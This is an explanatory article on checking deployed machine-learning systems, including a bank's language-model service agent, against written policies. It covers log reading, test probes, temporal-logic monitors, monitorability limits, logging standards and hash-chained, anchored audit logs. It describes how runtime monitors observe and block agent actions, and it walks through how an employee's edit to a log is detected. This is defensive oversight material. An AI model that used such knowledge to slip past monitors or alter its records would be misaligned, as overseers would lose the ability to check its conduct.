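# Checking a running machine-learning system for policy violations: reading its logs and sending it test inputs

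## What it means to monitor a deployed system for compliance

Monitoring a deployed machine-learning system for compliance means checking, while the system is in use, whether its behaviour meets a written requirement. The requirement may be a law, a contract, an industry standard or a rule the organisation set for itself. The evidence comes from records of what the system did for its users or from its answers to test inputs.

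*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function whose parameters come from data. It uses "machine-learning system" to mean the model together with the data sources, the code and servers that run the model, the application that uses its output and the people who act on that output. Such a system is deployed, or "in production", when it processes live data and its outputs affect users, other software or the organisation's decisions.

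Suppose a bank runs two such systems. The first is a credit-scoring model that the bank trained on past loans. It estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, and the bank's software uses that score to approve or refuse the loan. The second is a customer-service agent that runs on a language model (a model that generates text), which the bank rents from an outside developer. The agent can chat with customers, look up accounts, send emails and open complaint files. The bank tested both systems before it released them.

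### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Most testing before release happens in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report adds that the outputs of AI systems typically vary even when the input stays the same. A correct answer in a test is therefore weak evidence that a later customer who asks the same question will also get a correct answer. The problem is greater for an agent, a system that can act, because it chooses during the conversation which tool to call, what data to pass to it and what to disclose. The same agent can thus comply in one dialogue and fail to in the next, with no change in its code, its instructions or the model's learned parameters (its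 weights), as Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) observe in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*.

Deployed systems often change. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic attributed worse answers for some users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three separate changes. According to its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, none of them affected the programming interface through which other companies use the same models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes were to the product around the model, not its weights, and that each affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule. Testing the model alone would probably have found nothing. The complaints were about quality, not rule violations, but a similar update could just as easily remove the instruction that stops a bank's agent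 from advertising to people who never agreed to receive ads.

The credit-scoring model can go wrong even if nobody changes it. Different people may start to apply for loans, or a recession may change the link between income and repayment. Researchers call the second case concept drift, a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Naveed and colleagues call these problems silent failures because the servers stay up and the scores stay within their normal range.

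### Policies, properties and monitors

A policy is a written requirement on how a system must behave. The bank has five:

- The consent rule: no marketing email goes out before the bank has recorded the customer's consent.
- The complaint rule: every complaint gets an answer.
- The approval-rate rule: the loan approval rates of two groups of applicants differ by at most 5 percentage points.
- The matched-applicant rule: applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision.
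- The approved-version rule: the model that answers is the one that the bank approved.

A program cannot check a policy written for people until someone restates it as a property, a statement exact enough for a procedure to decide whether recorded behaviour meets it. Behaviour that fails a property is a violation. A trace is the ordered sequence of inputs, outputs and actions in one run of a system, and a log is the stored record of traces. Logs can have gaps, and people can alter them, so a log may not be a complete or accurate record of the system's behaviour.

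Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the idea a mathematical form. They write a property as a function

f : (I × O)⁺ → V

where I is the set of possible inputs, O is the set of possible outputs, and the raised plus sign stands for any sequence of input-output pairs that contains at least one pair. V is a set of verdicts. It can hold numbers, but in the version they use most it has three members: satisfied, violated, and not decided yet. A monitor is then a program that computes f.

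The third verdict is necessary because a monitor observes only the run so far. One of their examples is a shop that must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. The verdict stays open until one of these events occurs. If the shop ships first, the property is violated, and a later payment doesn't change that. If payment is confirmed first, the property is satisfied for the rest of the run.

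The consent rule has the same structure, although it looks like the easiest of the bank's five. The bank has to decide what counts as consent and check whether the log records every instance of it. For example, a customer might type into the chat that she already agreed yesterday. Kahani and colleagues, who use this same rule to test a shopping agent, do not count such a claim. In their set-up, only the application's own opt-in mechanism can create a record of consent. A bank could define consent differently.

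The complaint rule has no deadline. A complaint left unanswered for six months may still be answered tomorrow, so it is unclear when, if ever, a failure to answer becomes a violation.

No single refusal can violate the approval-rate rule, because the rule concerns a collection of decisions. To check it, the bank must decide what period to count over and how many decisions it needs before a gap of 6 points is more than chance. The matched-applicant rule does apply to single decisions, but it compares an applicant with someone who is identical except for sex. That second person has probably never applied, so the bank needs another source for the comparison.

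The approved-version rule fits the formula worst. Two versions of a model may give identical answers to everything customers happen to ask, even though only one complies. Any function of inputs and outputs alone must then return the same verdict for both, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### Reading logs and sending probes

Engineers who measure the internet have long distinguished active from passive methods. Morton (2016), in *Active and Passive Metrics and Methods (with Hybrid Types In-Between)*, calls a method active if it depends on a stream of data packets dedicated to the measurement, and passive if it relies solely on traffic that would be there anyway. A draft revision, *Active, Passive, and Hybrid* (Fioccola, 2026), keeps both definitions.

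Passive monitoring and active probing carry over to machine learning with little change. In passive monitoring, the monitor judges a system from the inputs that its users happen to send. For example, a bank might search last month's emails for any that went to a customer with no consent on record. In active probing, the monitor sends the deployed system chosen inputs, called probes, and judges the answers. The bank might submit a matched pair of loan applications, which differ only in one attribute that should not matter, such as the applicant's sex.

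Probes are useful because even a huge log can lack the cases that matter. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) studies this problem for an unreleased agent, when the only logs come from an older system or from human operators. It calls situations that the new agent would often reach but that the logs barely cover "audit blind spots". If the older system never took a certain action in a certain situation, more of its records will not show what that action leads to. Li and colleagues therefore run a small number of trials to fill these gaps. In two simulated environments and a case study with real driving logs, their estimates were more accurate than estimates from logs alone. A live bank's logs come from the very system being checked, but even there, more applications of the usual sort do not show how the model treats an unusual one.

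A test input shows only how the system responds to that input. Finding out whether a particular customer received an unlawful email in March requires checking the records.

### What sets compliance monitoring apart

NIST defines monitoring broadly. For Rao and colleagues, the post-deployment period begins once a system is in at least partial working operation, and monitoring is any type of measurement, potentially continuous, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. They derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring measures whether its infrastructure maintains consistent service. Human-factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including how transparent the system is to them. Security monitoring checks for openings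 to attack and misuse. Compliance monitoring measures adherence to laws, regulations, standards, controls and guidelines, where a control is a measure by which an organisation prevents or detects violations of its own policies. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects on human flourishing.

The categories overlap. Compliance took up a relatively small share of the workshop remarks and the literature, and the difficulties people raised with it were mostly about what to monitor, less about how.

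Much of what companies call model monitoring checks functionality rather than compliance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. The guidance covers a credit-scoring model but not the bank's service agent, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. A scoring model that performs well may still fail on compliance, for example if it predicts repayment as well as ever while the approval rates of two groups drift 8 points apart. It may also become less accurate without violating any policy, unless a policy sets a minimum accuracy. The review by Naveed and colleagues lists compliance and governance as one of fifteen kinds of monitored property. The evidence for monitoring tools of any kind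 is thin. Of 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

Computer scientists distinguish runtime verification, in which a monitor observes a running system and reports violations, from runtime enforcement, which prevents them (*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, 2026). *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes enforcement as also controlling whether an operation goes ahead. A single program can do both jobs. The monitor that Kahani and colleagues built stands between the agent and its tools, and at each step it allows the action, removes data that the action does not need, or blocks the action. It keeps one trace of the actions that went ahead and another of everything the agent attempted, because the first alone would not show a reviewer how often the agent tried to break the rules. Blocking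 does not help when the violation is a failure to act, such as leaving a complaint unanswered.

Active probing sends test inputs to the deployed system, with its current instructions, tools and data. Evaluation before release can use exactly the same inputs, but it sends them to a test copy.

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria by someone independent of the work. It can lead to assurance, a stated degree of confidence on which others may rely. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish monitoring from auditing mainly by time: a monitor runs alongside the system, while an audit looks back. In software the difference is small, since anyone can run a monitor over a stored log, step by step, and get a verdict for each moment. Usage is also not settled. Li and colleagues use "auditing" for the estimate they make before release, while *Towards Auditing AI Systems in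 the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses it for continuous checks on live systems, which others would call monitoring. Participants in the NIST workshops asked what the difference was.

### Who monitors, and what they can see

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), laws and standards usually place the main responsibility on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system. These organisations rely on the operational data they can access. Users, outside auditors and researchers supply information missing from that data.

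How much each party can check depends on its access. Vadlamani and colleagues sort it into three levels. White-box access includes the internals, such as the weights and the training data. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access lies in between, for instance documents and tests under controlled conditions. Applied to the bank's service agent, with the developer and the bank as separate parties, the picture is roughly this:

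| Who monitors | Logs | Public interface | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | At most the requests that reach its own servers | Yes | Yes |
| The bank, which deploys it | Full logs of conversations, emails and complaints | Yes | No, unless the developer grants access |
| Outside auditor | What the bank or the developer hands over | Yes | Partly, under controlled access |
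| Regulator | What it has the power to demand | Yes | Sometimes |
| Customer | Only the customer's own conversations | Yes | No |

The bank developed the credit-scoring model itself, so its staff can inspect everything. With the rented language model, the bank and the developer each hold only part of the evidence. The guidance from the Federal Reserve and other regulators warns banks that a vendor may not give them the code, data or methodology behind a product. The developer, in turn, does not see what its customers do with the model's answers. The EU's AI Act tries to address this problem. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep checking compliance after a system reaches the market, partly with information from the organisations that deploy it.

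A customer sees very little, but can notice at once when a complaint goes unanswered or an unwanted advertisement arrives. The approved-version rule is more awkward because the bank made the rule and must show that it complies, but only the developer can look up which weights produced a given answer.

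## Turning a written policy into something a monitor can check

A monitor computes a function from finite traces to verdicts, so to automate a policy, engineers have to define that function exactly. They write a short formula, and a general procedure works out the verdict for any trace from it. They can't list the verdicts individually because there are infinitely many possible traces.

One widely used language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its building blocks are propositions, simple statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "a marketing email goes out". A component called the labeller reads the raw emails and chats and determines which propositions are true. Alamdari and colleagues write it as a function

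L : (I × O)⁺ → 2ᴾ

where P is the set of propositions and 2ᴾ is the set of all its subsets. The labeller may need the whole history up to the present step, because the latest message often means little alone. "Yes, please" is consent only if the previous message asked for it. If the labeller gets this wrong, the verdict can be wrong too, however sound the logic.

### The operators

LTL adds four temporal operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies).

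| Operator | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | □p | p is true now and at every later step | □¬leak: the agent never reveals another customer's data |
| Eventually | ◇p | p is true now or at some later step | ◇answer: an answer comes at some point |
| Next | ○p | p is true at the next step | ○receipt: the next step is a receipt |
| Until | p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | hold U approval: a payment stays on hold until a manager approves it |

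Some authors write G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "next". "Eventually p", or ◇p, is short for true U p, and "always p", or □p, is short for ¬◇¬p.

"Until" is stronger than it sounds, because p U q requires q to happen. Let *ad* mean that a marketing email goes out to a customer, and *consent* that the bank records her consent. The obvious translation of the consent rule is ¬ad U consent. But under that formula, a customer who never agrees to ads and never gets one counts as a violation, which the bank surely doesn't intend. The usual remedy is the "weak until", p W q, which abbreviates (p U q) ∨ □p. The consent rule then becomes

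R = ¬ad W consent

In words, no ad goes out before consent, and if consent never comes, no ad ever goes out.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a log is always finite. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, dealt with this by introducing a third truth value, "inconclusive". After a finite trace, the verdict on a formula is:

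- satisfied, if the formula is true of every infinite continuation;
- violated, if it is false of every infinite continuation;
- undecided, in all other cases.

Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, call a finite trace a good prefix if every continuation satisfies the rule (the verdict is "satisfied") and a bad prefix if every continuation violates it (the verdict is "violated"). Both verdicts are permanent because every continuation of tomorrow's trace is also a continuation of today's.

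### Working through the consent rule

A program cannot inspect infinitely many continuations one by one. A technique called progression avoids the need by rewriting the formula after each event. It separates what the current event must satisfy from what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and keeps only the second part. Write P(φ, σ) for the formula that remains of φ after an event σ, where σ is the set of propositions true at that step. Bauer and Falcone give these rules:

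- P(p, σ) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise
- P(¬φ, σ) = ¬P(φ, σ)
- P(φ ∨ ψ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∨ P(ψ, σ), and likewise for ∧
- P(○φ, σ) = φ
- P(□φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∧ □φ
- P(◇φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∨ ◇φ
- P(φ U ψ, σ) = P(ψ, σ) ∨ (P(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

True and false stay as they are. Putting the rules for "until" and "always" together gives the rule for the weak until, which for the bank's formula reads

P(R, σ) = P(consent, σ) ∨ (P(¬ad, σ) ∧ R)

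Here is a trace for one customer:

| Step | Event | True propositions | Calculation | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks about mortgage rates | none | false ∨ (true ∧ R) | R | undecided |
| 2 | She types that she agreed to ads yesterday | none | false ∨ (true ∧ R) | R | undecided |
| 3 | The agent emails her a bank statement | none | false ∨ (true ∧ R) | R | undecided |
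| 4 | The agent emails her a mortgage offer | ad | false ∨ (false ∧ R) | false | violated |
| 5 | She ticks the opt-in box | consent | false stays false | false | violated |
| 6 | The agent emails her a second offer | ad | false stays false | false | violated |

The labels in steps 2 and 3 depend on the bank's earlier decisions to count only the opt-in box as consent and not to count a statement as marketing. The formula becomes false at step 4, and the consent at step 5 comes too late to change that.

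If she had ticked the box before the first offer, the calculation at that step would have been true ∨ (true ∧ R), which is true. The verdict would then be "satisfied" for good. That is a problem if she withdraws her consent a month later, because no later ad could violate the formula. The formula is faithful to the written rule, which doesn't mention withdrawal. To cover it, the bank could add

□(withdraw → (¬ad W consent))

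Each withdrawal then creates a fresh ban on ads, which lasts until she consents again.

Alamdari and colleagues use progression in their monitoring system, TRAC, partly because people can read the remaining formula and see which obligations are still open. Staff can also add or drop a rule without rebuilding the monitor. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes the more common method, which compiles the formula into a finite-state machine. For the consent rule, that machine needs only three states, one for each verdict.

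Progression can make the remaining formula grow as events accumulate, although Bauer and Falcone found that a few simplification rules usually prevent this. Progression can also fail to reach a verdict even when the answer is already settled. For example, the formula □p ∨ ◇¬p is true of every trace, since p either always holds or fails at some point, but as long as p holds, the rules above return the same formula and the verdict stays undecided. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but cite a later paper by Bauer and Falcone, who consider such cases rare in practice.

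### What a finite trace can prove

The consent rule is a safety property, which means that any infinite trace that violates it has a finite part that already proves the violation. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) say a safety property rules out a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can remedy. An ad sent before consent meets both conditions.

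A co-safety property is the counterpart of a safety property. If an infinite trace satisfies it, some finite prefix of the trace already proves that. For example, "The customer eventually gets a copy of her contract" is a co-safety property because it is satisfied once the copy arrives, whatever happens later.

In general, observing a program up to now can reveal that it has violated a safety property but cannot establish that it satisfies one, as Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019). Suppose a customer never consents to ads, and the bank's agent sends her none for a year. The verdict is still undecided, because the agent could send one tomorrow. If the monitor has reported nothing, the bank can say only that the monitor has found no violations so far, not that it has proved compliance.

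The complaint rule is harder. In LTL it reads

□(complaint → ◇answer)

This is a liveness property, which means that any finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. If a log contains 500 unanswered complaints, but the bank answers them all tomorrow and nobody ever complains again, the infinite trace satisfies the formula. The same reasoning works for any number of complaints and any delay, so no finite trace can prove a violation. No finite trace can prove satisfaction either, since a new complaint could arrive and remain unanswered forever. A correct monitor for this formula therefore always returns "undecided".

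A deadline solves the problem by turning the rule into a safety property. Suppose the bank requires an answer within 30 days. If a complaint arrives on 3 March and has no answer by the end of 2 April, the rule is violated, and a later answer cannot undo the violation.

A two-day deadline is short enough to work out by hand. With one step per day, the formula is

□(complaint → (answer ∨ ○answer ∨ ○○answer))

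Suppose a complaint arrives on Monday. If it goes unanswered that day, the remaining obligation is answer ∨ ○answer, meaning an answer on Tuesday or Wednesday. If it goes unanswered on Tuesday too, the obligation becomes answer, and if Wednesday also passes without an answer, it becomes false.

The trace must also record the passing of time. If the log contains only messages, nothing appears in it when the bank fails to reply. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) therefore treats a clock tick as a separate event in its examples. A monitor can then count the ticks after each request and refute a claim such as "every response takes at most 30 ticks" as soon as the count passes 30 without a response. When many complaints are open at once, the bank also has to match each answer to its complaint, for instance by running a separate copy of the formula for each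 file number.

However, the deadline changes the policy, because an answer on day 31 violates the new rule even though it meets the original one. If the original rule comes from a law or a contract, the bank can adopt 30 days as an internal standard, but the monitor's results will show only whether the bank met that standard, not whether it complied with the law or contract.

### When no verdict is possible

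Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a property monitorable if every finite trace can be extended by a finite sequence of events that leads to a final verdict. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. The complaint rule without a deadline is not monitorable, because no continuation of any finite trace can produce a verdict on it. Researchers call such traces "ugly".

Aceto and colleagues give another example, the requirement that a certain event, such as a recovery from failure, happen only a finite number of times. After any finite trace, the event could still recur forever, which would make a verdict of "satisfied" wrong, or never happen again, which would make a verdict of "violated" wrong. A monitor that makes no mistakes can therefore never give a verdict on this requirement.

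For some properties, whether a monitor can reach a verdict depends on what happens during the run. Suppose a bank lets a new customer choose between a phone call and email. If she chooses the call, the bank must phone her at some point, and the monitor can give a verdict once it does. If she chooses email, the bank must keep sending her statements forever, and the monitor can never give a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso propose "partial monitors" for such properties, which detect when a verdict has become impossible and stop, freeing computing resources for other work.

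Researchers disagree on the definition of monitorability. Aceto and colleagues discuss the property "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", which is monitorable under a widely cited definition but not under stricter ones that cover only safety properties. A monitor for this property can report a failure when one occurs, but it will never report anything if the system runs forever without failing or succeeding. A company buying a monitoring tool should therefore ask whether it catches every violation of a given rule or only some.

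### Rules about rates

The approval-rate rule limits the gap between two groups to 5 percentage points. Suppose the bank has approved 400 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 480 of 1,000 in the other, a gap of 8 points. It then approves 480 of the next 1,000 in the first group and 420 of the next 1,000 in the second. The overall rates are now 44% and 45%, within the limit. If the rule covers all decisions the bank will ever make, no verdict is final, because later decisions can always close a gap or open a new one.

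Long-run averages have the same problem. Henzinger and colleagues show that no finite trace can refute a claim that the average response time is at most a given value, or a claim that it is at least that value. The bank can solve this by fixing a period. If the rule applies to each calendar quarter, the counts are final when the quarter ends, and the monitor can treat the quarter's log as one long trace and compute the gap from it.

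### Rules that compare two runs

The matched-applicant rule requires the same decision for two applicants who differ only in sex. No single trace can show a violation. Suppose a bank refuses a woman with an income of €40,000. The bank may refuse everybody, which complies with the rule, or it may refuse women but approve men with the same file, which does not. The trace would be the same in either case. The same argument works for any other trace, because a bank that gives everyone the same decision always complies.

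Clarkson and Schneider developed the concept of a hyperproperty for such rules. An ordinary property divides traces into allowed and forbidden ones, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are allowed. A hyperproperty instead divides whole systems into allowed and forbidden ones, where a system is the set T of all traces it can produce. The bank's rule becomes:

For all traces t and t′ in T, if the applications in t and t′ are the same apart from sex, the decisions are the same.

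Their main examples come from computer security. One is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. In the bank's rule, the applicant's sex corresponds to the secret and must have no effect on the decision.

It takes two traces to violate the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call this 2-safety, because the "bad thing" consists of at most two finite traces. They prove that checking such a rule on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on two copies running side by side. The bank can therefore submit a matched pair of applications, combine the two runs into one trace and use an ordinary monitor to check that the decisions agree.

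This works well for a scoring model that always gives the same score to the same application. If a system's answers vary by chance, two identical applications can get different decisions, so a difference within a matched pair no longer shows that sex affected the decision. The bank would then have to restate the rule in terms of probabilities and test many pairs.

Some hyperproperties are harder to refute, such as a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system. For any finite set of slow runs, there could be enough fast ones to bring the mean within the limit.

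### Rules about the system's identity

Comparing more runs does not help with the approved-version rule. The rule concerns which weights produced the traces, and two versions of a model with the same set of traces satisfy the same hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider argue that hyperproperties can express every policy about a system, but only if a system is nothing more than its set of traces.

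The bank can work around this by adding evidence to the log. The model's developer could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that will almost certainly change if the weights do, and attach it to each answer. The rule "the fingerprint is always the approved one" is then an ordinary safety property. But the monitor now checks a statement about the model, so its result is only as reliable as the party that supplies the fingerprint.

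### What formulas leave out

Many policies use words such as "fair" and "appropriate", which have no agreed translation into logic. Alamdari and colleagues warn of the "formalism trap", a term from a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and others for the mistake of treating a formal rule as if it captured the full meaning of a social concept. The choice of formula also determines whose interests the monitor protects.

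The bank's approval-rate rule and matched-applicant rule are both attempts to make "treat applicants fairly" precise. Suppose the scoring model uses only income, and the women who apply earn less on average than the men. Every matched pair gets the same decision, but the approval rates may differ by 8 points. The bank could close the gap by accepting lower incomes from women, but then some matched pairs would get different decisions. A model can pass either test and fail the other, so neither test alone can define "fair".

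A requirement can also stay vague after it is written as a formula, because the labeller still has to interpret its terms. One requirement that Alamdari and colleagues consider is that a service agent always greet the customer warmly. The formula is simple, but somebody has to decide which greetings count as warm.

Defenders of formal rules reply that people can at least dispute a formula once it is written down. A customer group that thinks 5 points is too generous can argue for 3. The gap in the consent rule, which did not cover withdrawal, was easy to find because the formula was explicit. The bank's two fairness rules conflicted before anyone formalised them, but the word "fair" hid the conflict. Alamdari and colleagues cite work by Khoa Lam and others, who want audits to use explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague judgements that a system is "fair" or "safe".

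This reply is convincing only if the people affected can see the formula and have some power to change it. Alamdari and colleagues note that audits rarely involve people harmed by the system. Even a well-chosen formula tests only part of what "fair" means, so it is safer to keep the written policy as the authority and treat the formula as one test of it. A system can then pass the test and still be found to violate the policy.

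A policy may impose duties on the bank itself, such as assessing the model's likely impact on applicants before using it, training the staff who review refusals, or appointing someone who is responsible for the system. If two banks had the same model, the same customers and identical logs, but only one had carried out an impact assessment, a monitor that checks only the system's behaviour could not tell which one. Software could check that the bank filed a document called "impact assessment" before the launch date, but an empty document would pass. Someone has to read the assessment and question the people who wrote it to find out whether the bank did the work.

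## What a log must contain, and when it can be trusted

A monitor can evaluate a formula only if the log holds the facts that the formula refers to. To check its five rules later, the bank needs roughly these fields:

| Field | What the bank records | Why a check needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message or loan application | Shows what the system responded to |
| Output | The agent's reply, or the score and the decision | Shows what the system did |
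| Tool calls | Each email, look-up or new complaint file, with the data sent and the response | Shows actions that never appear in the chat |
| Model and configuration version | A fingerprint of the weights, plus the instructions and tools in use | Decides the approved-version rule |
| Policy version | The text of each rule on that day | Lets a reviewer apply the rule then in force |
| Time | Date, time and position in the sequence | Decides what came first |
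| Identity | The customer, and the agent or employee who acted | Links events about the same person |
| Consent events | Every opt-in and withdrawal, and how it happened | Decides the consent rule |
| Human overrides | Any change that staff made to the system's decision | Shows the decision the applicant received |

Different machines' clocks disagree, so a log can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the agent emails an offer at 10:01 and the customer opts in at 10:02. If the clock behind the opt-in form runs two minutes slow, the log puts her consent at 10:00 and doesn't show the violation. In *Proof of Execution*, a design for recording what AI agents do, Rhodes and Kang (2026) avoid this by letting only the component that writes the log assign the official time. They also judge each action by the permissions in force when it happened, so a permission withdrawn at step 5 doesn't invalidate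 an action at step 3. The policy version lets the bank do the same, since a rule it tightens in June should not turn May's emails into violations.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a change in the deployed model can make earlier evidence less representative of the current system. If the records don't state the model version, a reviewer can't tell which old test results still apply.

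### Two violations that a missing field would hide

Suppose the bank's customer database stores only each person's current consent status. The agent emails a customer an offer on 4 March, and she opts in on 9 March. When a monitor compares the email log with the database on 31 March, it finds "consent: yes" and reports nothing, because the database doesn't record when she opted in.

Violations of the approval-rate rule can go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose the scoring model recommends approval for 450 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. Loan officers then refuse 80 of the recommended applicants in one group and none in the other. The real approval rates are 37% and 45%, a gap of 8 percentage points, but a log that omits human overrides shows 45% for both. If staff instead correct unequal recommendations, the same log shows a violation that did not affect any applicant.

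### Debugging logs and audit records

Engineers keep debugging logs to find faults, so they might store every error but only one in a thousand successful requests, and delete everything after two weeks. This works well for debugging but not for checking compliance. An email sent before the recipient consented, for example, is a successful request if the mail software sends it without error, so the log would probably omit it.

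An audit record has to convince someone who was not there and may not trust the bank. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes it as "evidence production designed for the auditor, the regulator, and the incident responder". Rhodes and Kang similarly distinguish audit records from the traces produced by tools such as OpenTelemetry, which follow a request through a company's software. Traces help engineers debug the software, but they do not establish that each step had permission.

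Rhodes and Kang also want a reviewer to be able to replay a run, so the log must contain the responses the agent received as well as the requests it made. If the agent looked up an account balance in March, the log must contain the balance it received, because the account has changed since.

In a single-machine prototype, this record-keeping added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of simultaneous tasks. A standard run of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, most of it captured inputs, so an agent that reads long documents would need far more space. These figures come from a small test by a company that develops such software.

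### What the draft standard asks for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Under the public draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an organisation uses risk to decide which events a system should detect and which of those it should log. The organisation must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover, where applicable, the precision of timestamps, the limits that privacy and storage impose, and what the system does if the log's memory fills up.

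The draft groups the triggers for logging under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These triggers include user requests, software errors, signs of unwanted bias and model drift. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, the log must include error codes, severity, the steps the system took to recover, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

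The draft emphasizes faults, but most violations of the bank's rules would occur while the software runs normally. The bank would therefore have to go through its own policies and list the events that each one depends on. Some of the draft's provisions are also weaker than the bank needs. It recommends timestamps but doesn't require them, and it requires related events to be traceable only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

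CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, a European companion to the ISO/IEC text, adapts that text to the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. Two of the draft's definitions suit the bank's rules well. An "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, such as a reply that never comes. "Traceability" includes being able to verify from the logs that the system operated in line with the version placed on the market, which is close to the bank's approved-version rule.

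Neither standard was final in June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. ISO's catalogue lists the final draft as under development. The German standards body DIN describes the document as a project in its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and offers only the December 2025 draft. The final text may differ from the 2025 draft.

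### How to detect a changed record

Even a log with every required field is poor evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. The usual protection uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and almost any change to the text gives a different one. Nobody can in practice find two texts that share a code if the function is sound.

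A separate code for each record would achieve little, because whoever edits a record can compute a new code for it. A hash chain therefore includes the previous code in each calculation. If H is the hash function, rᵢ is record number i, and ‖ means joining two texts, then

h₁ = H(r₁) and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Each code thus depends on every record up to that point. Here is a chain of four records for one customer, with invented four-character codes (the widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters):

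| Record | Original content | Original code | Code recomputed after a change to record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: she asks about mortgage rates | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 4 March: the agent emails her a mortgage offer | 52ab | e903 |
| 3 | 9 March: she ticks the opt-in box | b8d4 | 1f60 |
| 4 | 12 March: the agent emails her a second offer | 09f7 | c25a |

Record 2 is evidence of a violation. Suppose an employee changes "a mortgage offer" to "a bank statement", which needs no consent.

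1. If the employee changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes the code for record 2 gets e903, but the log contains 52ab.
2. If the employee also replaces that code with e903, record 2 passes. The auditor then combines e903 with record 3 and gets 1f60, but the log contains b8d4.
3. If the employee replaces the codes of records 3 and 4 as well, the whole chain is consistent again. It now ends in c25a instead of 09f7.

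The chain alone cannot expose the third attempt, so the bank also anchors the log by regularly sending its latest code to an outside party, such as an auditor or a timestamping service, which stores the code with the date. That party does not need to see any customer data. If it received 09f7 on 12 March and the log now gives c25a, someone has changed the log. Earlier anchors help locate the change. The code from 3 March still matches but the code from 4 March does not, so the change is in record 2.

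Anchoring also reveals when someone has deleted records from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but consistent chain. It does not protect records written since the last anchor, so a bank that anchors once a day could still rewrite the current day's records before anchoring them. In Rhodes and Kang's design, the recording component also signs each record with a secret key. This stops an employee without the key from forging a record, but anyone who controls the key still can. Rhodes and Kang's guarantees therefore depend on the key being kept safe.

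To check one record in a hash chain against a later anchor, an auditor has to process every record in between. A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining codes in pairs. For the same four records, the bank first hashes each one separately to get the codes a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄. It then computes

b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄) and root = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)

and anchors the root. To prove that record 2 belongs to the log, the bank hands over that record with a₁ and b₂. The auditor computes a₂ from the record, then b₁, then the root, and compares the result with the anchored one. The altered record would give a different a₂ and therefore a different root. For a log of about a million records, the proof needs only 20 codes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A customer could use the same method to check a record about herself without seeing anyone else's.

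### Missing and false records

Hash chains and Merkle trees show whether someone altered a record after the bank anchored it. They do not show that the bank recorded every event, or that a record was true when the system wrote it. The chain stays intact if the software never logs an offer the agent sends, or mislabels the offer as a bank statement when first logging it. CEN's draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", and a hash chain establishes neither.

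Rhodes and Kang prove that an attacker who gets a false run past their checks must have forged a signature, broken the hash function or benefited from a failure in how the organisation set up the system. Missing records are a setup failure, and stronger cryptography does not make them less likely.

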